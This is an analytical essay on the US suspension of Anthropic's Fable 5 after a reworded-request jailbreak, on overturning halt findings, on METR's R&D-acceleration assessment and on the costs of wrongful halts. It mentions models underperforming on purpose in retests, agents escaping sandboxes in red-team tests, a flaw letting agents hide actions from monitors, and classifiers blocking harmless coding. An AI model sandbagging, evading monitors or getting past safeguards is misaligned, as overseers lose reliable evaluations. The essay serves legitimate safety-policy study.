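Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the research paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review. The researchers then reworded the request and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts for testing repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work.

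Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and reported that many weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It tested at least eight models on the exploit demonstration, and all of them could reproduce it, even Claude Haiku 4.5.

### The comparison with weaker models

If a jailbroken model writes an exploit that much weaker models can also write, the exploit is little evidence of whether the jailbreak reached Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. An observer could reasonably conclude that the jailbreak had unlocked everything the model can do if only a model as strong as Mythos 5 could have written the exploit.

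Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a given jailbreak unlocks a model's full ability, and that a fully unlocked model would certainly find the flaws in question. If the jailbroken model finds them, the official's estimate rises to 85% if a model using only ordinary skills would find them 2% of the time, but only to 10.5% if it would find them 95% of the time.

The jailbreak was real, but if Anthropic's results are right, it didn't support the conclusion officials drew from it. Attackers also get little uplift from Fable 5 when it provides only what they can already get from Kimi K2.7, which US export controls cannot reach.

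However, weak examples don't rule out more serious uses of the technique. To find out, evaluators would have to test it on flaws that weaker models cannot find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but it did not describe such a test or say how often each model succeeded. Success rates matter because an attacker would get much more from a model that finds a flaw every time than from one that finds it once in 50 attempts.

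The weaker models may also be dangerous. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used a less powerful Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine. If that is typical, the comparison shows that Fable 5 added little danger, and a regulator might reasonably worry about the other models too.

Anthropic's own rules partly support the government. In a post after Fable 5's return, Anthropic listed exploit development among the activities the model's classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic calls the case borderline, but the safeguards arguably missed something they should have caught, even if the result was harmless.

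Other specialists agreed with Anthropic, but few could check its results. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They also argued in their letter that other models could reproduce the findings, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the signatures can't be counted as 80 independent confirmations.

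### The government's reasons

In his letter of 12 June, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, but he did not explain what those users could do with them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally.

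Officials made the stronger claim to reporters that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. If that is true, Anthropic's comparison addresses only part of the evidence, because it covers only Amazon's report. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour.

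An official also told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. This argument would justify some caution even if Amazon's examples were trivial. A small weakness in the safeguards matters more when the model is more dangerous, because someone may later find a way to exploit it further.

Other complaints were about Anthropic's conduct, and no test of the jailbreak could have settled them. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that officials had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, when they learned that a foreign organisation they linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked that access without any such threat. Officials also said Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report as unimportant, while the company's side denied refusing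 to fix anything and said the government had approved Fable 5's release. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out.

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked whether hostility towards Anthropic had influenced the decision. The administration had quarrelled with the company earlier in the year over military uses of its models. But that June it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which suggests it was worried about more than one developer.

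In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such evaluations, but S&P Global (2026) reported no results from such an assessment. The letter went out a day after Jassy's call, so any evaluation of the jailbreak itself must have been quick.

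### Correction, repair or bargain

Anthropic's account contains some evidence that the government corrected a mistake. The company says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI believed this about the old safeguards, the government's own testers doubted the main reason for the order. However, this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI may have put it more cautiously.

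There is also evidence of a repair, since Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's announcement, which referred to the risks "now presented" by the two models. The word "now" suggests that he thought the risks had changed, not that he had originally misjudged them.

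Lutnick also attached conditions. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. If officials had concluded that Fable 5 was never a threat, they would have had less reason to make its return conditional.

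The order in which the models returned also suggests that the Commerce Department was not simply correcting a mistake. Mythos 5 came back first, although it has fewer safeguards, and only approved organisations could use it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick, in his letter of 26 June, cited "significant progress" in the talks and said appropriate safeguards were in place. If he had decided by then that the jailbreak was harmless, he could have released Fable 5 on the same day.

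No official appears to have said publicly that the order was a mistake. Outsiders can't tell whether officials lifted the controls because a new classifier fixed a dangerous jailbreak or because it gave both sides a convenient way to end the dispute. Publishing the department's evaluation, as a proper reopening procedure would have required, might have settled the question. On the available evidence, officials probably overstated what the jailbreak had unlocked.

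The repair, a new classifier, stayed in place after the order ended. Anthropic says it blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase but promised to reduce it.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it had already made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Security workers joked on launch day about the basic tasks the model refused. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to remove the behaviour in Amazon's report would make the model worse for defenders, and complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" after it returned. If the jailbreak was harmless, users are getting a worse product because of an unnecessary fix.

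### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced that it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
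- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic later published a draft scale based on these criteria, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors add up the scores on the four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level. They can raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software or if nobody can fix it soon, but they cannot lower it.

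Capability gain matters most because a score of zero on it makes the jailbreak CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been severe, but it would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

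If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would also score zero for capability gain and rank as CJS-0. The draft therefore gives decisive weight to the argument Anthropic had used in its own defence. The argument is good, but making it a rule is risky because jailbreaks of every other company's models may score lower whenever one company releases a strong model with poor safeguards. Scores could then stay low even as all the models became more dangerous.

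The scale also rates jailbreaks, not models, so a CJS-0 score would not show that a model was below a halt threshold. The draft does not specify who decides when a developer and a government disagree about a score. Anthropic told officials on 12 June that other models could do what Amazon had made Fable 5 do, but the officials imposed the controls anyway.

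## What evidence can overturn a positive finding

The evidence that can overturn a finding depends on the claim behind it. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that weaker models could write the same exploit. This was a good reply to the government's argument, but it would not have overturned a finding based on a different claim.

### From a success to a finding

Many findings claim that a model can do something, such as break into a hardened browser. One genuine success proves a claim like this, and later failures don't disprove it. A climber who has reached a summit once was able to climb the mountain, even if she turns back on her next ten attempts. A developer that reruns a test and gets a string of failures has therefore not shown that the finding was wrong. It has to find a fault in the reasoning that led from the success to the finding:

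1. The model passed the test.
2. It passed by using the ability that the evaluators wanted to measure.
3. It could use that ability outside the test, in the conditions that the threshold describes.
4. What it could do there meets the threshold as written.

The finding loses its support if any of these statements is false. If the model copied the answer, its success isn't evidence of its ability. If the ability is real but wouldn't lead to harm outside the test, the finding fails even though every test result is correct, as happened with saccharin. The last statement can also be hard to settle, for instance when a threshold is vague about how many hardened systems it requires, as OpenAI's is in saying "many".

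Refuting the argument for a finding does not prove the opposite. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report cited a staff survey as part of the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do such research. Similarly, if a model's only success on a test was an artefact, reviewers still need other evidence to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

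Failures count against a finding when it is about how often a model succeeds. Suppose a policy halts any model that can complete at least half of a certain kind of task, and a model passes 6 out of 10. Evaluators then give it 100 new tasks of the same kind, and it passes 30. A model with a true success rate of 50% would pass 30 or fewer only about once in 25,000 such tests, so the finding should be withdrawn.

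A success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's AI agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. A test with equal numbers of each would give a score of 52%, while one with nine coding tasks for every monitoring task would give about 30%. A reviewer could therefore overturn a finding that a model completes "half of research tasks" by showing that the mix was unrealistic, which would not require new tests.

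A model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous. If it breaks into a system on 2% of attempts and an attacker can easily retry, 200 independent attempts give a 98% chance of at least one break-in. Ten failed reruns would be almost no evidence against the positive finding, because such a model would fail ten times in a row 82% of the time. Evaluators would need about 150 consecutive failures to be 95% confident that the success rate was below 2%.

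### Ways to re-examine a finding

The easiest check is to read the transcripts, which record what the model did at each step of the test. They may show that it opened a file containing the answers, or that the grading program accepted broken code. Reading them doesn't require a second test, in which someone could change the result by making the model try less hard. But transcripts can't show whether a model that took a shortcut could have succeeded without it. A transcript with no sign of these problems isn't conclusive either, because the model may write out a solution it remembers from training without saying so.

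To find out whether the model needed the shortcut, evaluators have to remove it and rerun the test. If the model still passes, the case for the finding is stronger. If it fails, the shortcut probably explains the original success, provided nothing else has changed. Evaluators should keep the model version, harness, computing budget and number of attempts the same, because changing any of these could also cause a failure. They should also check that a person or another model can still complete the task, in case removing the shortcut has made it impossible.

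Repairing the test does not remove answers from the model's memory, so evaluators also need fresh tasks, preferably unpublished ones. Fresh tasks may be harder, but evaluators can check this by running an older model whose training ended before the original test came out. Suppose the suspect model drops from 80% on the old tasks to 45% on the new ones, while the older model drops only from 40% to 37%. The new tasks are then only slightly harder, and memorised answers probably explain most of the suspect model's drop. If the older model had also lost nearly half its score, harder tasks would be the likelier explanation.

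Running weaker models on the same tasks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5, can refute a finding about uplift but not one about an absolute level of ability, such as OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity. If a weaker model could also break into many hardened systems without human help, both models would have crossed the threshold.

Trials with human participants give the most direct evidence about uplift, but a trial that finds no difference is only convincing if it was large enough to detect one. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 6.6% of novices without AI completed the core tasks. A trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as theirs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Recruiting that many people for weeks of laboratory work would take a long time, and the halt would have to continue meanwhile.

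### Retests that share a flaw

Two tests that agree are stronger evidence than one only if a single fault could not have misled both. Several laboratories found the same tumours in rats fed saccharin, but more rat experiments could not have shown that the inference from rats to humans was mistaken.

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of the models that lack an ability. If a second test has the same error rate and its errors are independent of the first test's, both will wrongly pass such a model only 0.25% of the time. But if four of those five percentage points come from leaked answers that help equally on both tests, both will wrongly pass it about 4% of the time, so the second test adds very little.

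Repeated failures can also share a cause. If a harness tends to crash during long tasks, a capable model will fail in every laboratory that uses that harness. Reviewers should therefore ask whether the tests share tasks, a harness, a grading method or assumptions about how to get the model's best performance. An outside evaluator that runs the developer's tasks in the developer's harness can catch dishonest reporting, but any fault in the tasks or harness will affect its results too.

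### Who gains from a low score

A developer whose model is under a halt has a strong interest in a low score on the retest. It can get one without faking anything, by using an older harness, allowing fewer attempts or spending less time on the prompts. It can also run many retests and publish only the most favourable. If each retest has an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will miss it. Announcing every retest in advance and publishing all the results would prevent this selective reporting. It would also help if people with nothing to gain from a low score did the elicitation.

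A model can also perform below its real ability, possibly because a low score would serve some goal it acquired in training. A negative retest therefore needs evidence that the model made a full effort. Such evidence could be that the model did as well as usual on other tasks that require the same skills, or that it still failed after evaluators trained it on similar tasks, though neither would be proof. A developer has a stronger case if it can show that the original success was an artefact, because that argument does not depend on a new score.

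### METR and Anthropic on the pace of research

The reverse disagreement arose in autumn 2026, when Anthropic said it had not crossed a threshold and METR thought it might have. The threshold concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. It has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to extra computing power or other inputs.

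This is not a halt threshold. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps by then to monitor everything that happens in its AI development and to make its AI harder to steal.

In its public risk report that August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably but put the speed-up below a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version, which METR read, adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI, although it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times (Zvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Cotra notes that by early November the company was saying in its share-sale filing that it "may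 imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, as one of its main measures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi quotes METR's overall judgement that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

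The two organisations disagreed less than these numbers suggest, because they measured different things. METR estimated the total acceleration from all causes and then guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not caused a doubling. But its policy, as Cotra describes it, requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause, so Anthropic could still be over its threshold on the same numbers.

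METR also had newer data that included three unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October. Zvi says that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Both estimates also depend on the chosen starting point. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* points out that Anthropic's analysis of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, showed a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

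The cause is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. That would be a product improvement that AI need not have helped to research. But reasoning models had appeared by 2024, so they can't easily explain why Anthropic's progress sped up in October 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

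Anthropic staff using its most capable internal model gave a much higher figure for their own work, reporting that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR found such reports hard to interpret. Kwa, a METR researcher speaking for himself, recalls a study in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

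Even a real gain in researchers' output would not speed up research by the same amount, because experiments need computing power as well as people. Kwa uses a rough formula from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

speed-up = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *L* is the increase in what researchers get done, and *C* is the increase in computing power. If computing power stays constant (*C* = 1), *L* has to reach about 3.5 for research to go twice as fast. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers had previously spent half their time on code and AI helped with nothing else, Kwa calculates that their output would have risen by a factor of √8, or 2.83, and research would be 1.77 times as fast. Both figures are too high if AI writes wordier code than people. With the staff's figure of 12, the formula gives a speed-up of 3.9,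 well above METR's estimate, so either the staff overestimated their productivity or the formula is wrong.

METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and it is uncertain how far it applies to the rest of research. On 20 November, METR followed it with a study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do because they favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark.

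A constant overstatement would not affect METR's result much, because METR compared growth rates and the same error would be present in both periods. But Naam also thinks the gap between benchmark-based forecasts and real work is widening. If the benchmarks themselves are drifting away from real work, METR's figure is too high.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report and was published on the same day as its main assessment, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra, who also works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed it. METR's wording fits the public evidence better, because the plausible range runs from 1.3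 to 3 and the threshold is 2. That evidence would justify a precautionary finding but not a definite one.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Rodriguez, the redactions covered most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal (the passage appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

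Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that the Indian news site ETV Bharat reproduced, he defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to its policy.

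A developer that wanted to overturn a halt finding could have equally good reasons to keep its evidence secret, and outsiders would have just as much trouble checking its case. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so a body with the power to demand the undisclosed evidence would know what to ask for, and Zvi wants Congress to subpoena that evidence.

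## What a wrongful halt costs

Collecting the evidence to overturn a finding can take months, and the halt usually continues in the meantime. During a wrongful halt, the developer pays for computers and staff that it can't fully use, earns some of its revenue late or never, and may fall behind rivals. Its users have to keep using an older model. The best guide to the size of these costs is a series of pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, although none of them resulted from a false positive.

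### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's two main pauses followed security failures. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused reinforcement learning, a training stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced this pause on 18 August. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August and was still withholding some smaller experiments after that. Its separate restrictions on Astra did follow a capability finding, but later tests supported that finding.

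In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune.

In August, Anthropic saw no need to pause. By November, it had told Axios that it had delayed a stage of pretraining (when a model learns patterns from large amounts of data) to strengthen safety. Exame (2026) relays the statement but doesn't report how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

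Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what any of these pauses cost. OpenAI said in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts estimated OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That estimate does not include the cost of the pause.

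### Computing capacity and staff

OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the specialised chips that do most AI computing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose a halt left 100,000 such chips idle for two weeks, and each cost $3 an hour to rent. The price is an assumption, but it gives an idea of the scale:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $3 = $100.8 million

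The developer can't recover the hours lost to a wrongful halt, but it can usually resume training from the last saved version of the model and so keep the work it has already done.

Most of the chips can be put to other work during a halt. OpenAI reports that, in the week after it restricted Astra on 7 August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work it analysed. The amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which shrank by only about 2%. The replacement work was probably less valuable, because otherwise OpenAI would have given it the chips already.

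A broader halt leaves fewer alternative uses for computing capacity. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a software service that its training depended on, then restored it with tight restrictions. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the restrictions, and OpenAI does not say how much of the spare capacity it used for other work.

Who pays for idle chips depends on the contract. Tangermann reported in *OpenAI’s Obsession With Data Centers Is Running Into Trouble*, citing CNBC, that OpenAI owned no data centres outright in March 2026 and bought capacity from companies such as Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. A developer that has promised to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it bears the loss. If the developer can cancel at short notice, the cloud company has to find another customer.

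The developer also has to keep paying its staff. They can do other work, but a halt on internal use would take away their best tools. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. During the September pause, researchers presumably had to use weaker agents or do more of the work themselves. A halt that covers internal use can therefore slow all of the company's research, including projects unrelated to the suspect model.

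Some costs continue after a halt. OpenAI estimates that its added monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Press reports made this sound larger. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, for example, described a 20% increase in computing overhead during development. If running the monitored models made up half of a project's computing, the total would rise by only 10%. eWeek also reports that OpenAI does not plan to pass the cost directly to customers, so it will have to accept lower margins or save money elsewhere.

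Very short halts are cheap. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping 100,000 chips for six hours by mistake would waste $1.8 million at the assumed price, and a large developer can afford quite a few such mistakes.

### Lost and delayed revenue

A developer with annualized revenue of $65 billion takes in $1.25 billion a week. If a halt stopped all its sales, it would lose about $2 billion in revenue over 11 days, or $2.5 billion over two weeks. Either loss is small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI counts as severe harm. The developer would lose less profit than revenue, because it would spend less on running its models for customers.

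A halt on training doesn't immediately stop any of these sales. Forlini notes that OpenAI kept working on customer-facing products throughout the August pause. A halt on release delays income from the new model, but the old ones keep selling. Even when a suspension took Claude Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, Anthropic could still sell its other models.

The $1.25 billion a week is an upper bound on sales lost during the halt, but a delay can also reduce sales afterwards. Suppose the developer's revenue doubles every year, all the growth comes from new models, and a two-week halt makes every later model two weeks late. The developer would then take in about $2.4 billion less over the year after the halt begins, almost as much as it would lose by selling nothing for two weeks. These assumptions are pessimistic, since existing models also win new customers and a developer can make up some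 lost time by using more computing power. But they show why a developer might object strongly to a halt that costs it nothing in the first week.

The developer recovers delayed revenue if customers wait for the new model, but customers who sign long contracts with a rival may be gone for years. The rival then gains much of what the developer loses, so the developer's lost sales overstate the cost to the economy as a whole.

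### What users go without

Most users get more benefit from a model than they pay for, and they lose that extra benefit without compensation when the model is halted. They can usually switch to the best model still available, so their loss is the difference in benefit between that model and the halted one.

When a halt rests on a false positive, users lose less than they thought in the field where the model was overrated. If the model is much worse at finding software flaws than its developer had believed, for example, security teams missed out on less help. The greater loss is in the model's other uses, such as ordinary programming or medical research, where nobody disputed its ability.

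Delay reduces some benefits more than others. Exame reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with help from a research version of Claude. Mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859, so a halt that delayed the proof by a month would have done little harm. A month can matter much more to a hospital with an undiscovered flaw in its software, because attackers may find the flaw first, and releasing the model later would not undo the damage.

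### Halting alone

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that his company "will act unilaterally in the meantime", in a statement reproduced in the forum post *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* that week.

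How much a developer loses by halting alone depends on how far ahead it was. Edwards and Emberson (May 2026) put open models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading developer stopped completely for two weeks and the others kept up their pace, it would lose about 12% of that lead, and a four-month halt would eliminate it. Closed rivals may be much less than four months behind, in which case the developer could lose first place even in a two-week halt.

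These figures hold only if all progress stops. OpenAI's progress did not stop, because it moved computing power to other models and continued some of its smaller training runs. It released Astra six days after restarting its largest run, and Exame reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. The pauses evidently did not stop OpenAI from releasing models for long, though nobody knows what it would have released without them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new safety requirements slow releases.

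A lost lead is harder to recover than idle capacity. When the halt ends, the developer resumes at its old pace, so it doesn't regain the lost ground unless it finds more computing power or its rivals have setbacks. If the rival that overtakes it is less careful about safety, the public is also worse off. A government should consider that possibility when halting one company's model on weak evidence.

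### Halting together

If all developers halt for the same period, they stay in roughly the same order, and none of them loses customers to another. Users lose more than they would if one company halted alone, because they can't switch to a rival's new model. One mistaken finding would also harm developers whose own models nobody had found dangerous.

A halt gives developers more to gain from cheating. Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, and both agree to halt for six months. If the second secretly continues at its old pace, it will be two months ahead when the halt ends. The advantage grows with the length of the halt, and a developer outside the agreement gets it without cheating. A developer that suspects the finding was wrong has another reason to cheat, since it will see little danger in continuing.

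OpenAI's experience in August suggests that such cheating could be difficult to detect. Its researchers quickly found other uses for the chips they could no longer use for Astra. An inspector who saw busy chips during a joint halt would therefore have to find out what they were running, which is much harder than checking whether they were switched on. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries.

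### What a halt can yield

A halt can have some value even if the reason for it was wrong. OpenAI used its September pause to test its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many popular web programs use. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that attackers could have exploited it to run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the error was a security problem, but no release had included it. Updated versions came out after OpenAI reported the flaw, so the pause helped protect many people who had no connection with the company.

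Finding these flaws is a benefit of halting only if OpenAI would not have found them anyway. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. By November, OpenAI was running break-out tests continuously while it trained new models. The September pause probably led to the discoveries sooner, because engineers had to test the defences before resuming training. But a developer can do much of this work without a halt.

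The benefit of a halt triggered by a false positive would depend on how the developer used the time. Improvements to isolation and monitoring would still be useful for its next model. If staff instead spent the halt checking the disputed test, they might at least improve it.

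## Weighing a wrongful halt against a wrongful resumption

Even after months of checks, reviewers may not be certain whether a model crossed its threshold. They still have to keep the halt or end it, and either decision could be wrong. The better choice depends on how likely it is that the model crossed the threshold and how much harm each mistake would do.

### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that the model truly crossed the threshold, given all the evidence so far. Let *C* be the loss from keeping a wrongful halt, and *L* the loss from a wrongful resumption.

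- Keeping the halt is a mistake if the model had not crossed, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × C.
- Ending the halt is a mistake if the model had crossed, so its expected loss is p × L.

Keeping the halt is therefore better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L is 20 times C, as it would be if the halt cost $2.5 billion and a wrongful resumption had a one in ten chance of causing $500 billion in damage. (L is the average loss, here $50 billion, not the worst case.) The halt should then continue until p falls below 1/21, or 4.8%, so a model that is 90% likely to be harmless should stay halted.

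Now suppose the reviewers start at p = 60% and order retests. Each retest comes back negative 20% of the time if the model is over the line and 90% of the time if it isn't. A negative result is 4.5 times as likely from a model below the threshold, so it divides the odds that the model crossed by 4.5:

| Negative retests in a row | Odds that the model crossed | Probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
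| 1 | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.074 to 1 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.016 to 1 | 1.6% |

The third negative result brings p below 4.8%, assuming the retests are independent. If they shared a flaw, p would fall more slowly.

A model below the threshold has a 73% chance of three negative results in a row, while one above it has a 0.8% chance. A positive retest multiplies the odds that the model is above the threshold by eight. The reviewers would then need four negative results in all instead of three.

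Nobody can estimate L precisely, but good retests make this less of a problem because even a much larger L requires only a few more of them. If L were 5 times C, the cut-off would be 16.7% and two negative results would be enough. If L were 40 times that, or 200 times C, the cut-off would be 0.5% and it would take four.

### When another retest is worth the delay

The harm from a wrongful halt grows with its length. Suppose each month of it does one unit of harm, and a wrongful resumption does 240. A 12-month halt is then justified if the probability that the model crossed the threshold is above 4.8%, and a 24-month halt if it is above 9.1%. A one-month halt is justified above 0.4%, provided that something will remove the danger by the end of the month.

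Later months may cost more than early ones, because customers leave and rivals catch up. If the monthly cost rises by 10% each month, a year's halt costs about 21 units instead of 12, and the cut-off becomes 8.2%. A developer that has already lost six months of sales can't get them back by resuming, so only future costs should count in deciding whether to end the halt.

Suppose two retests have come back negative, p is 6.9%, and the halt will otherwise last another 12 months. The reviewers have three options:

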